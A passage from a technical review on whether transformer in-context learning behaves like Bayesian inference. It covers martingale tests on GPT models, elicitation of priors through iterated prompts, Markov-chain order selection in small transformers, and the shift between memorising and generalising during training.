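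As the lists grew, the posterior samples moved from the memorising posterior towards the generalising one, in line with earlier work on task diversity. Some networks first generalised and later memorised during training. For the urns, the samples moved this way with longer lists, but the network's predictions on the same prompts did not. This is the best sign that sampling adds information, although the two measurements differ somewhat. The prediction measure averaged over all positions in the 16-draw prompt, including the earliest, where the network behaved more like the memorising predictor. The samples start from the complete prompt and depend on the network's behaviour over the next 239 draws. They also come from one training run per list length, so we can't tell how much the results vary between runs.

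### Exchangeability and other assumptions

The argument for predictive Monte Carlo requires *exchangeability*, which means that reordering a sequence doesn't change its probability. For coin flips, heads-heads-tails must be as probable as tails-heads-heads. By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had drawn a hidden distribution once and then drawn every item from it independently. For coin flips, the long-run share of heads equals the probability of heads under that hidden distribution. In regression, the items are input-output pairs, and reordering must keep each pair together.

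Because each state in a Markov chain depends on the one before, its sequences have a weaker symmetry than exchangeability. Two sequences are equally probable if they start in the same state and contain the same transitions equally often. For example, *aabab* and *abaab* both start with *a* and contain *aa* once, *ab* twice and *ba* once. If the sequence also keeps returning to every state, then by a theorem of Diaconis and Freedman there is a hidden table of transition probabilities, which can be recovered from the transition frequencies in the long run.

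The training sequences have these symmetries by construction, but the method needs them in the sequences that the network generates. Those may lack them, because a trained network only approximates its training mixture. *TabMGP* (2025) uses a weaker condition, requiring only that the predictions converge as the sequence grows. This makes the samples well defined but doesn't ensure that they follow from Bayes' rule. *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) notes that the limit does give the ordinary Bayesian posterior when the generated sequence is exchangeable.

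Aswadi and colleagues did not verify any of these conditions for their networks. They argue that agreement with a known reference validates the samples whether or not the conditions hold. The results are therefore less secure for the unfamiliar regression prompts, where the samples could have shown something new, than for cases where the reference already gave the answer.

### The martingale test

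An experimenter can at least look for violations. Suppose a Bayesian with a uniform prior has seen 5 ones in 32 tosses and gives the next toss a probability of 6/34 of being a one. If they generate that toss themselves, their prediction for the following one rises to 7/35 after a one and falls to 6/35 after a zero. The average is

$$\tfrac{6}{34}\cdot\tfrac{7}{35} + \tfrac{28}{34}\cdot\tfrac{6}{35} = \tfrac{6}{34},$$

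the same as before. Predictions that stay the same on average in this way form a *martingale*. The property follows from exchangeability, and it makes intuitive sense, since generated tosses contain no new information about the coin.

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested whether Llama 2, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 behave like Bayesian predictors. They gave the models data from a simple source and had them generate more. They used one statistic to check whether the average generated value drifted along the sequence, and another to check whether later changes were related to an earlier value. A model failed a check if its statistic fell outside the 95% range for a Bayesian predictor that went through the same sampling procedure.

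After 50 coin tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Failures were more common when they generated 100. With 100 numbers from a Gaussian with mean −1, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 departed from the reference in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on a task with written records of symptoms and disease. Falck and colleagues suggest that these two models' extra training to follow instructions may explain why they did worse on coins than the largest GPT-3.

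They also measured how uncertainty shrinks with more data. For a Bayesian, the spread of the estimates from the generated tosses should fall roughly as one over the square root of the number of observed tosses, provided the continuations lengthen in proportion to that number. It fell more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had few tosses. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate.

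Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. The evidence rules out exact exchangeability, but long sequences are a severe test. If a model had a 1% chance of going astray at each step, 63% of its 100-step continuations would contain an error. Falck and colleagues therefore relied mainly on short continuations and reduced the influence of outliers.

Passing the test wouldn't establish exchangeability either. Suppose a predictor moves its probability of heads a tenth of the way towards each new outcome. If it starts at 0.5, its probability of heads is 0.495 after heads then tails, and 0.505 after tails then heads. The order matters, so the predictor is not exchangeable. Yet its average prediction stays the same while it generates its own tosses, so it passes the test.

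#### Replies and later tests

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models violate exchangeability but ask how much this increases log loss. They take a model's gap to Bayes, averaged over different orders of the same examples, and split it into the gap that remains after averaging the model's predictions over the orders and the extra gap from using a single order. Suppose the Bayesian probability is 0.5 and the model gives 0.6 for one order and 0.4 for the other. Each prediction has a gap of 0.03 bits, but the average prediction is exactly right, so the whole gap comes from using a single order.

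Chlon and colleagues mixed 1% of a uniform distribution into the models' predictions before measuring the gap. On prompts with 256 coin tosses, the gap was 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion version. With four possible symbols, the gaps were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. The predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to the plain frequencies in the prompt, especially on short prompts, where plain frequencies wrongly assign zero probability to any symbol that hasn't appeared yet.

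These gaps are small if you need only the next prediction, but predictive Monte Carlo uses hundreds of predictions in a row. If a gap of 0.020 bits persisted through 450 generated tosses, it would add up to 9 bits, enough to make the continuations differ greatly from a Bayesian's. Chlon and colleagues therefore answer a different question from Falck's and don't show that sampled continuations would recover these models' posteriors.

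The evidence on TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions for small tables of data, is more encouraging because it shows that a model's samples can be useful even when the model fails the martingale test. Aswadi and colleagues report that Nagler and Rügamer found that TabPFN fails this test. *TabMGP* found that TabPFN also departs from a weaker condition, but that the uncertainty ranges from its samples still contained the true value about as often as they should.

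*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) tries to preserve Bayesian behaviour in language models by shuffling the examples and filtering out generated data that departs from it. This may improve estimates of uncertainty, but the filtered data can't be used to test whether the model shows Bayesian behaviour on its own.

### Iterated in-context learning

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) avoid long continuations by using a chain of short, separate prompts. In one experiment, they told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked it to predict his lifespan. A program then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and the next prompt asked about a man of that age. If the method works, the predicted lifespans after enough rounds are samples from the model's prior.

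Suppose, for example, that a Bayesian choosing between the 20% and 80% coins gives the 80% coin a prior probability of 0.75. In each round, the Bayesian sees one toss and names a coin at random, picking each with its posterior probability. The experimenter then tosses the named coin to produce the next round's data. If the chain starts with a toss of the 20% coin, the probability of naming the 80% coin is 0.53 in the first round, 0.68 in the second and 0.73 in the third, and it settles at 0.75. If the chain starts with a toss of the 80% coin, the probability starts higher and falls to 0.75. This is a form of *Gibbs sampling*, which alternates between drawing a hypothesis given the data and drawing data given the hypothesis.

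Convergence to the prior depends on the responder sampling each answer from the posterior. If the responder always names the more probable coin instead, they name the 80% coin after heads and the 20% coin after tails. The chain then settles at 0.50, so the result doesn't reflect the prior. The experimenter must also generate data with the probabilities the responder assumes. If the responder sampled correctly but thought the coins came up heads 10% and 90% of the time, the chain would settle at 0.69. Finally, the chain must be able to reach every hypothesis and run for long enough.

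Griffiths and Kalish proved convergence to the prior for Bayesian learners in 2007. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), Ren and colleagues showed in 2024 that this result also holds for language models if their in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference. Zhu and Griffiths call the same assumption the main limitation of their method.

They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each task. For everyday quantities such as lifespans, film lengths and baking times, the most common values matched those from earlier experiments with people. For the lengths of pharaohs' reigns, GPT-4's values were more accurate than those of people, who tend to overestimate them. For the date of the first Mars colony, the chains settled around a median of 2050. There was no human prior to compare with that date, and it also depends on the choice of a uniform distribution for generating the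 data.

#### The disputed coin result

In the coin task, GPT-4 saw the number of heads in 10 tosses and predicted the number in 100 more. A program then simulated 10 tosses of a coin with the predicted bias. Over repeated rounds, the predicted biases gathered near 0 and 1. Zhu and Griffiths interpreted this pattern as GPT-4's prior, and it resembled results from people.

*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) offers another explanation. Suppose the model repeats the observed frequency, answering 30 heads in 100 after seeing 3 in 10. The next 10 tosses, drawn at that frequency, will vary by chance, and eventually a round will produce 0 or 10 heads. From then on the frequency can't change, so every chain ends at 0 or 1, whatever the prior. A chain that starts with 3 heads in 10 ends at 1 with probability 0.3.

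Cui and Yu tested for this by varying the starting number of heads, because a chain that samples from the posterior should eventually give the same distribution from any start. GPT-4o mini failed the test, and the share of its chains that ended at 1 followed the formula. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku gave the same distribution from every start, centred near 0.5, and Llama 3.1 70B consistently favoured low values. All six models passed when predicting lifespans. Zhu and Griffiths's lifespan result is therefore more credible than their coin result, although Cui and Yu did not test the original GPT-4.

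Chains can pass this test without recovering the prior. The responder who always names the more probable coin reaches 0.50 from either start, although their prior is 0.75. GPT-4o may be a real example. Its coin chains always ended near 1, which Cui and Yu attribute to the model avoiding predictions of 0 heads, so that chains could get stuck only near 1.

A recovered prior is more convincing if it predicts answers outside the chain. Zhu and Griffiths checked this for judgements about how strongly a protein turns a gene on or off. They put the recovered prior into a Bayesian model and compared the model's predictions with GPT-4's answers to new questions. For proteins that turn genes on, the correlation was 0.86 with the recovered prior and 0.85 with a uniform prior, which assumes no preference. For proteins that turn genes off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the typical error was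 slightly larger with the recovered prior. The recovered prior may be roughly right, but it predicted these answers little better than the uniform prior did.

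## Testing small transformers whose training mixture is known

Experiments on small transformers trained on known mixtures can test directly whether a network weights templates according to Bayes' rule. They also help explain why networks often favour the simpler of two templates.

Experiments with a single template can't show which template a transformer prefers, but they provide a baseline for how closely its predictions can match Bayesian ones. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, a transformer with 2.67 million parameters learned to predict arbitrary one-to-one mappings of 20 symbols. The entropy of its predictions differed from the Bayesian value by 0.003 bits on average. A network of similar size without attention was off by 1.85 bits, so training on the right data doesn't guarantee agreement. On hidden Markov models with five hidden states, a transformer's error was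 0.000075 bits at the training length of 20 observations and 0.029 bits at 50.

### Markov chains of different order

The Markov chains discussed so far have order 1. In a chain of order 3, the next symbol can depend on the last three symbols instead of only the current one. The order-3 template contains the order-1 template, because the two earlier symbols may have no effect. Any sequence from an order-1 chain therefore fits both templates.

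Deora and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters on sequences of 300 symbols from an alphabet of three. Each sequence came from a new random Markov chain, equally likely to be of order 1 or order 3. They then tested the transformer on sequences from unseen chains, comparing its prediction for the next symbol with two sets of frequencies from the same sequence. *Bigram* frequencies count how often each symbol has followed the current one, and *tetragram* frequencies count how often each has followed the last three.

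The network's predictions were closest to the bigram frequencies on order-1 sequences and to the tetragram frequencies on order-3 sequences. A two-layer network trained on orders 1 and 2 switched in the same way. Tetragram frequencies would eventually give the right answer for an order-1 chain too, but they need more data. In 300 symbols, the current symbol has typically occurred about 100 times, while the last three have occurred in that order only about 11 times.

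Deora and colleagues explain the switch with the marginal likelihood. For a long sequence $X$ of $T$ symbols from an alphabet of size $V$, a standard approximation is

$$\log_2 p(X \mid s) \approx \log_2 \hat p_s(X) - \frac{V^s(V-1)}{2}\log_2 T,$$

where $\hat p_s(X)$ is the probability of the sequence under the best-fitting chain of order $s$. The last term is the Occam factor written as a penalty. The number of free probabilities, $V^s(V-1)$, is 6 for order 1 and 54 for order 3, so at $T = 300$ the penalties are about 25 and 222 bits. On an order-1 sequence, the best order-3 chain fits only about 35 bits better, and it does so by chance. Order 1 therefore wins. If the sequence really has order 3, the advantage in fit grows in proportion to $T$ while the penalty grows with its logarithm, so order 3 wins once the sequence is long enough.

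At this length, 11 occurrences of each three-symbol history are too few for the approximation to be accurate, and it overstates the margin. If all three symbols are always equally likely, the exact expected evidence for order 1 is only about 18 bits. That still means odds of more than 200,000 to 1, so the test is easy enough that a network could weigh the evidence quite badly and still choose the right order.

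The comparison with raw frequencies is also coarse. Suppose a three-symbol history has occurred 11 times, and one of the symbols has never followed it. That symbol's tetragram frequency is 0, but its Bayesian predicted probability under order 3 is 1/14. The results therefore show which template the network's predictions resemble more, but not how closely its template posterior matches the exact one.

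#### Other lengths and orders

Deora and colleagues also trained a network on sequences of 400 symbols and tested it on sequences of various lengths. On order-1 sequences, its predictions stayed close to the bigram frequencies at every length. The tetragram frequencies were a much worse match for short sequences, which Deora and colleagues take as further support for a simplicity preference. But tetragram frequencies are very noisy in short sequences, so any good predictor's output would be far from them.

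The same network was not trained on chains of order 2 or 4. On order-4 sequences, it followed the tetragram frequencies, which correspond to order 3, the highest order in its training data. On order-2 sequences of 300 symbols, it did not clearly match either the trigram or the tetragram frequencies. Its predictions were only 11% further from the worse match than from the better one, compared with 162% for order-1 sequences and 107% for order-3 sequences.

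If the network generally preferred the simplest sufficient explanation, it would have matched the trigram frequencies. A Bayesian predictor trained on orders 1 and 3 has no separate template for order 2, and order 1 doesn't fit these sequences, so it would treat them as order 3. The ambiguous result counts against a general preference for simplicity, but confirming the Bayesian account would require comparing the network's output with the exact order-3 prediction instead of the raw frequencies.

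#### Rare templates and small networks

Changing the training mixture had an effect that Bayes' rule doesn't explain. Deora and colleagues varied the share of order-1 sequences from 10% to 90%. The network learned to use bigram frequencies on order-1 sequences even when those sequences were rare. As order-3 sequences became rarer, the network took longer to learn the tetragram frequencies, and when they were rarest it tended to treat order-3 sequences as if they had order 1.

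A 90% prior for order 1 adds only 3.2 bits in favour of order 1. A typical order-3 sequence of 300 symbols provides tens of bits of evidence against order 1, so the Bayesian reference would still choose order 3. The network's error must therefore come from training. Doubling the number of sequences per training step from 32 to 64 let the network learn order 3 at more lopsided mixtures, which also suggests it had seen too few order-3 examples.

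Small networks made a similar error. A six-layer transformer with only 30 numbers to represent each token learned the bigram frequencies but not the tetragram frequencies. All the wider versions learned both, and the widest learned them fastest. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time, needed considerably more parameters than transformers to choose the right order. The Bayesian reference is the same for all these networks, so their differences reflect how easily each can learn it.

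### Linear functions and a small grammar

For linear functions, Deora and colleagues used the nested pair described earlier, in which the smaller template sets half the weights to zero. They trained 12-layer transformers on functions of 10 or 20 inputs, with both templates equally common. When the functions had 20 inputs and the prompt contained between 10 and 19 examples from the smaller template, the network's answers were much closer to the least-squares solution using only the first 10 inputs than to the one using all 20. On functions from the larger template, its answers followed the 20-input solution.

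Deora and colleagues derive a large but finite Bayesian advantage for the smaller template. Without noise, 11 examples make the advantage infinite, because a function with 20 random weights has probability zero of producing 11 outputs that some choice of 10 weights can reproduce. So although both templates fit these prompts, the Bayesian reference assigns probability one to the smaller one. The network evidently learned to treat such a fit as evidence for the smaller template, but the experiment doesn't test which template it would prefer if their probabilities were close.

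The training schedule could also have favoured the smaller template, because training began with functions that had few nonzero weights and added more over time. When Deora and colleagues removed this schedule, the network took much longer to train but ended up with the same preference.

Panwar and colleagues obtained similar results with a mixture of ordinary linear functions and linear functions with only three nonzero weights. The network performed about as well as least squares on prompts from the ordinary functions, and on prompts from the others it performed about as well as Lasso, a regression method that favours solutions with few nonzero weights. It nearly matched networks trained on only one of the two kinds of function.

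Deora and colleagues also tested a small grammar in which the evidence builds up more slowly. The simple template produces only the strings *ab* and *ba*, in unknown proportions, and the complex one can also produce *aa* and *bb*. If all possible proportions are equally likely in both templates, then after $n$ strings without *aa* or *bb* the Bayes factor for the simple template is

$$\frac{(n+2)(n+3)}{6}.$$

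This gives 3.3 after two strings and 57 after 16. About 16 complete strings fit in the 50 tokens they used. A single *aa* reduces the value to zero.

The four-layer network could be tested on the second letter of a string, since the simple template never repeats the first letter. Its predictions closely matched the simple grammar on prompts from the simple template and were closer to the complex grammar on prompts from the complex template. They became less accurate when the prompt was very short. The reference would also split its probability between the templates after two or three strings, so this decline alone doesn't indicate an error.

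### Shifts, swaps and three-cycles

Dalal and colleagues provide a stricter test because they compare networks with the exact Bayesian prediction at each position. In all the results in the table, the tokens are numbers and the templates are equally common in training. The entropy error is the average absolute difference in entropy between the network's prediction and the exact Bayesian one. The posterior error is the same average for the implicit posterior over templates.

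| Templates | Parameters | Entropy error | Posterior error |
|---|---|---|---|
| shifts and all one-to-one mappings of 16 symbols | 2.8 million | 0.12 bits | 0.04 |
| same | 25 million | 0.008 bits | not given |
| same | 152 million | 0.005 bits | not given |
| swaps and all one-to-one mappings of 16 symbols | 2.8 million | 0.011 bits | 0.004 |
| swaps and three-cycles of 12 symbols | 2.8 million | 0.077 bits | 0.001 |

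On shifts, the smallest network's entropy was within 0.02 bits of the reference by the fifth pair. If this figure and the average of 0.12 bits describe the same prompts, most of the error fell on the first few positions, at around 0.3 bits each. The choice of template is still in doubt at those positions, so the average understates the network's error in making that choice. When a pair contradicted a shift that had fitted until then, the network's uncertainty rose in a single step, as the reference's did.

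The larger networks came much closer to the reference, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. Dalal and colleagues report an error of 0.008 bits for a network with 25 million parameters. In a separate run, a network of the same size still had an error of 0.097 bits after 436,000 training steps, nearly three times as many as in the standard run. They don't explain the difference.

#### Swaps against all mappings

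Mappings that swap symbols in pairs are *self-inverse*: applying them twice returns the original symbol. The smallest network matched the reference about ten times more closely on these than on shifts. On the self-inverse mappings, its entropy error was already 0.058 bits after 10,000 training steps and fell steadily to 0.011. On shifts, without a special training schedule, for about 80,000 steps the network only excluded outputs that had already appeared, then learned to recognise shifts quite suddenly.

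Dalal and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because attention is well suited to finding an earlier pair whose output is the current input, whereas shifts require modular arithmetic. They did not look for attention heads that find such pairs, and they saw the sudden improvement on shifts in a single run.

The order of the inputs may have helped the network with swaps. In both training and testing, an earlier output appeared as a query after every two new inputs. The Bayesian reference used the same order, so the comparison is fair, but the network could have learned where these queries occur. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that only a random order would rule this out.

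#### Why three-cycles are a different test

When one template contains the other, the crude rule of favouring the subset until a pair contradicts it works well. A valid pair can contradict a shift or a swap, but not the set of all one-to-one mappings. A network could follow this rule without comparing how well the two templates predicted the data.

The rule of preferring subsets doesn't help choose between swaps and three-cycles, because neither set contains the other. After a→b, the answer to the query b can rule out either template. So a preference for subsets alone can't explain the network's low posterior error.

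Swaps are still the smaller template, which gives them a slight advantage in the reference: their posterior is 0.53 after a→b and d→e. A network that matches the reference must give swaps the same advantage. The experiment can therefore show only that size has about as much influence as Bayes' rule requires, not that it has none.

The precision of that match matters because most queries on earlier outputs are easy. Once one of them has revealed the template, the posterior is 0 or 1. But a sequence has at most 12 pairs, so even if all the posterior error in the table came from the first such query, the average error there would be only about 0.01. A network with a strong extra preference for the smaller template would have differed from 0.53 by more than that.

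The entropy error was seven times as large as for swaps against all mappings, although the posterior error was smaller. This suggests that the network chose well between the templates but was less accurate about what each one predicted. Under the three-cycle template, for example, the earlier pairs determine which answers to the query b remain possible.

### Is the preference for simplicity built in?

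Deora and colleagues suggest, based partly on a test with GPT-4, that a preference for simple explanations may be inherent in transformers trained on diverse tasks. Panwar and colleagues conclude that transformers add no bias beyond that of their training distribution. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Deora's own Bayesian explanation requires only the Occam factor and a training mixture that includes the simple template. If the architecture favoured simplicity, the preference should persist even when the simple template is missing from training.

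Deora and colleagues ran this experiment, and the preference for the simpler template disappeared. A network trained only on order-3 chains used tetragram frequencies on order-1 sequences, and one trained only on order-2 chains used trigram frequencies. A network trained on linear functions of 10 inputs also followed the 10-weight solution when the last five true weights were zero. These networks had the same architectures and the same kind of training as the ones that showed the preference, so the training mixture must have made the difference.

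This is the best evidence against a built-in preference strong enough to override the mixture, but removing the simple template both sets its prior to zero and removes the reason to learn bigram frequencies. A network may then fail to use these frequencies because it has no preference for them, or because it never learned to calculate them. Nested templates don't allow the control prompt that would separate these explanations.

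#### Frequencies and unequal mixtures

Panwar and colleagues' wave experiment avoids this problem because the network learned every frequency in both versions. In the version described earlier, every training function could contain all frequencies from 1 to 10, and the 12-layer network favoured none of them.

In the second version, the training mixture had ten equally common templates that differed only in their highest frequency. Frequency 1 occurred in all ten, frequency 5 in six and frequency 10 in one. After two examples, this network clearly favoured low frequencies, but with enough examples it still recovered the correct ones. Panwar and colleagues also report that training data weighted towards high frequencies produced a preference for high frequencies. This reversal would be unexpected if the architecture itself strongly favoured smooth functions.

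The ten templates are nested, so the second version changed the Occam factor as well as the frequencies in the mixture. Another of Panwar's experiments removed the Occam factor by using two templates of linear functions, one with the first weight fixed at 3 and the other with it fixed at −3. These templates are mirror images, so neither is simpler or smaller than the other. Two thirds of the training functions had a first weight of 3.

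For some test prompts, Panwar and colleagues set the first coordinate of every input to zero, so the examples gave no information about the template. The network's implied first weight was then about 1 at every prompt length, which matches the average under the training mixture, $\tfrac23 \cdot 3 + \tfrac13 \cdot (-3)$. The network had therefore learned the mixture's proportions and used them when the examples didn't favor either template. This is clear evidence of a preference inherited from training, but the test can't show whether the network would also favor a simpler template if there were one.

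#### Which template the network learns first

The remaining evidence for a built-in preference comes from training. Small networks, and networks that rarely saw order-3 chains, treated order-3 sequences as order 1 when Bayes' rule did not favor order 1. The Markov chain results alone might suggest that transformers learn simple templates first and complex ones later or not at all.

Shifts are a counterexample, because the network learned the larger template first, by excluding used outputs, and recognised shifts only later. It also failed when the smaller template consisted of functions $ax + b$ modulo 17, even though these are easy to write down and the reference strongly favours them after a few consistent pairs. The posterior error was 0.87, so the network mostly treated them as arbitrary mappings. It failed in a similar way on shifts when symbols changed their meanings between sequences.

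Networks therefore seem to learn first whichever template is easier for them to compute. This is often also the simpler template in the Bayesian sense. Bigram frequencies, for example, are easier to calculate and belong to a smaller template. When the easier template is not the simpler one, as with shifts and $ax + b$, the network learns the easier one first. The evidence is still limited, because it comes from comparing different tasks and relies partly on single runs.

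A more direct test would keep both templates in training but make the simpler one less common, so that the mixture favors one template and the Occam factor favors the other. Deora's mixtures did this, but their long sequences contained so much evidence that the prior hardly mattered. Dalal and colleagues tested only equal priors. If swaps made up 10% of the training sequences and three-cycles 90%, the reference's posterior for swaps after a→b and d→e would fall from 0.53 to 0.11. If a network had learned both templates and still gave swaps a probability clearly above 0.11, neither the mixture nor the Occam factor could explain its preference.

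## Finding the cause when the model and the Bayesian reference disagree

A network may give a template more weight than the Bayesian reference does because its architecture favors that template, but there are other possible causes. The reference may use a prior that doesn't describe the network. The network may be at a temporary stage of its training, the symbols may hide the pattern it needs, or it may have too few layers or too little training. A large gap from the reference or a failed martingale test doesn't distinguish these causes, so the experimenter has to change one thing at a time and see whether the gap closes. The test prompts must also come from the training mixture.

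### A reference with the wrong prior

If the network disagrees with one Bayesian predictor but closely matches another, that is a sign of a wrong prior. In the linear regression experiment of Raventós and colleagues, the network fails to match the predictor that is optimal for its own training data.

The functions had 8 inputs, and each prompt contained up to 16 examples with a noise variance of 0.25. *Task diversity* was the number of weight vectors in the fixed training list. The main network, an eight-layer transformer, was trained on 128 million sequences.

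With up to about 64 vectors on the list, the network's error closely followed that of the memorising predictor, so it did well on listed functions and badly on new ones. With longer lists it moved towards ridge regression, the generalising predictor. At 32,768 vectors it did as well as ridge regression on new functions, while the memorising predictor was still clearly worse on them. Each vector had still appeared in about 3,900 training sequences at that list size, so there was plenty of training data on each one.

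Raventós and colleagues define the *task diversity threshold* as the number of vectors in the training list above which training on more sequences from that list moves the network closer to ridge regression, even though a solution with a lower training loss exists. Below the threshold, more sequences move the network towards the memorising predictor. They found the threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 vectors, whether they doubled the number of sequences per training step or the number of steps.

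This threshold varies even within linear regression. For a four-layer network it lay between 2,048 and 4,096 vectors, and making that small network deeper or wider raised it. The threshold also roughly doubled each time the number of inputs doubled, from about $2^{14}$ vectors at 8 inputs to $2^{16}$ at 32. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse.

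To test whether the network was still memorising, but imprecisely, Raventós and colleagues replaced each point in the memorising predictor's prior with a small Gaussian cloud and chose the width that worked best on new functions. The network still outperformed this blurred predictor at moderate task diversity. When the listed vectors came from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, a network above the threshold matched the best predictor for that distribution instead of ridge regression.

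A confirming test needs functions on which the two references clearly differ. Raventós and colleagues moved in steps from one listed vector to another, scaling each intermediate vector to the average length of the two. The function at the midpoint is new because its vector is not on the list. With 32 vectors on the list, the network matched the memorising predictor along the whole path. With 32,768, it did as well as ridge regression even at the midpoint. With 1,024, it beat the memorising predictor at the midpoint but did worse than ridge regression, so neither prior described the network's behaviour.

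### The stage of training

A network can match ridge regression at one point in training and the memorising predictor later. When this happens, its error on new functions falls and then rises again. Panwar and colleagues observed this for lists of intermediate length. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) calls it *transient ridge*. The same thing happens in tasks other than regression, so the general name is *transient generalisation*.

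Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters, again on functions of 8 inputs, with lists of 1 to 32,768 vectors:

| Vectors on the list | Error on new functions during training | Closest predictor at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or 8 | falls partway towards that of ridge regression, then rises | memorising |
| 16 to 128 | falls towards that of ridge regression, then rises to that of the memorising predictor | memorising |
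| 182 or 256 | falls, then rises partway | between the two |
| 362 or more | falls and stays low | ridge regression |

The networks that Carroll and colleagues trained stopped memorising at far shorter lists than Raventós's did. The two experiments used different network sizes and noise levels, and Carroll and colleagues judged the threshold by the final predictions instead of by the effect of more data. Experimenters therefore can't rely on a threshold from another experiment to choose which prior to use.

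The detour also appeared on functions from the list. Every list contained all the shorter ones, so Carroll and colleagues could compare all the networks on sequences from the one vector that all the lists shared. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which measurements vary most, to the predictions from all saved checkpoints. The second direction separated ridge regression from the memorising predictors, although the analysis included neither. Networks with short lists went straight to the memorising predictor, while those with intermediate lists first went towards ridge regression. The first two directions together account for only 27.5% of the variation.

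A comparison at the end of training would have missed this. The confirming test is to save checkpoints throughout training and plot the model's distance to both predictors at each one. If the distances are still changing at the last checkpoint, the final gap reflects a stage of training and could change after another 100,000 steps.

#### Why the general solution would come first

Carroll and colleagues use a result about Bayesian inference over a network's weights to explain why a network would learn ridge regression at all, given that memorising has a lower training loss. After $n$ training samples, the difference in loss between two solutions counts in proportion to $n$, while the difference in complexity counts in proportion to $\log n$. Bayesian inference can therefore favour a simple but less accurate solution when $n$ is small, then switch to a more accurate one as $n$ grows.

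Their measure of complexity, the *local learning coefficient*, is roughly the number of parameters a solution effectively uses. They estimate it from how much the loss rises when they disturb the trained weights. For memorising networks, it grew with the length of the list and overtook the value for ridge regression at about the length where the detours began.

Two results fit the theory less well. The coefficient stopped growing above 32 vectors, which suggests that those networks only partly approximated the memorising predictor. The theory also implies that every network should eventually move away from ridge regression, but those with 362 or more vectors never did. Carroll and colleagues list insufficient capacity, too little training and a loss of the ability to keep learning as possible reasons. They add that gradient descent may differ from Bayesian inference here.

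### Weighing fit against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues turn the same trade-off into a formula for the network's predictions. They assume that the network averages the memorising and generalising predictors, with weight $w$ on the memorising one. They then calculate $w$ as if it were the posterior probability of the memorising predictor after $N$ training steps:

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\eta}}, \qquad \eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K .$$

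The first term of $\eta$ measures fit. $\Delta L$ is the generalising predictor's average loss on sequences from the training tasks, minus the memorising predictor's. A perfect Bayesian learner would use every sequence fully, so its evidence would grow in proportion to $N$. A neural network's loss typically falls along a power law, with diminishing gains. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore let the evidence grow only as $N^{1-\alpha}$, and $\gamma$ sets its overall rate.

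$\Delta K$ is the extra complexity of the memorising predictor. Ideally, a predictor's complexity would be the length of the shortest program that computes it, but no algorithm can find that length in general. A practical substitute is to compress the predictor's code and data with several standard compression programs and take the smallest file size. The memorising predictor's file grows with task diversity because it has to include the predictor's list. Each file size is then raised to a power $\beta$, because a short program may still be hard for a transformer to learn. This gives $\Delta K = \ln 2\,(K_M^\beta - K_G^\beta)$, where $K_M$ is the memorising predictor's file size and $K_G$ is the other predictor's.

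Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$, $\Delta L = 0.05$ and $\Delta K = 10$. After 10,000 steps, $\eta = 100 \times 0.05 - 10 = -5$, so the weight on the memorising predictor is only 0.007. After 40,000 steps it is 0.5, and after 90,000 it is 0.993. Now suppose a longer list doubles $\Delta K$ to 20 and halves $\Delta L$ to 0.025, because the two predictors become more alike. The weight then takes 640,000 steps to reach 0.5, sixteen times as long. An experimenter who stopped at 500,000 steps could easily conclude that the network had settled on the generalising predictor.

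#### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to a subset of the list lengths and checkpoints from 11 training runs, then predicted the rest. They repeated this for 72 combinations of task, network width, prompt length and number of dimensions. For linear regression, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions on average. For draws from urns, the rank correlation was 0.97, and in a classification task the average agreement was 0.92. These results strongly support the formula as a description, because three fitted parameters were enough to predict many checkpoints left out of the fit.

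The formula also implies that the time until memorisation takes over should grow more than proportionally with the length of the list. This held in the urn experiments, where the learning rate was gradually lowered, although the two longest lists took longer than predicted. Wider networks memorised more, and the fitted $\beta$ fell as width increased. But Wurgaft and colleagues refitted $\beta$ for each width, so the formula describes the effect of width without predicting it.

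#### Objections to the account

The formula has only two predictors, so it can't describe a network that follows a third. Park needed four for the Markov chain experiments. Wurgaft and colleagues also tested the formula only on sequences from the training tasks, so we don't know how well it predicts answers on sequences from new tasks. They regard the link between compressed file size and difficulty for a transformer as a crucial limitation. The formula also approximates $\gamma$ as a constant, although $\gamma$ contains the predictor's own loss, which differs between the two predictors and changes with the list.

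Researchers also disagree about what counts as "Bayesian". Raventós and colleagues call the generalising networks non-Bayesian because they don't use the training list as their prior. Wurgaft and colleagues call the same behaviour approximately Bayesian if the Bayesian model includes a preference for simple predictors and allows for inefficient use of data. The networks' predictions can't settle this, because the two sides disagree about what belongs in the prior. An experimenter who allows these additions should set their values on some training runs and test them on others, because otherwise the values could be adjusted to explain almost any mismatch.

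#### Whether memorisation always returns

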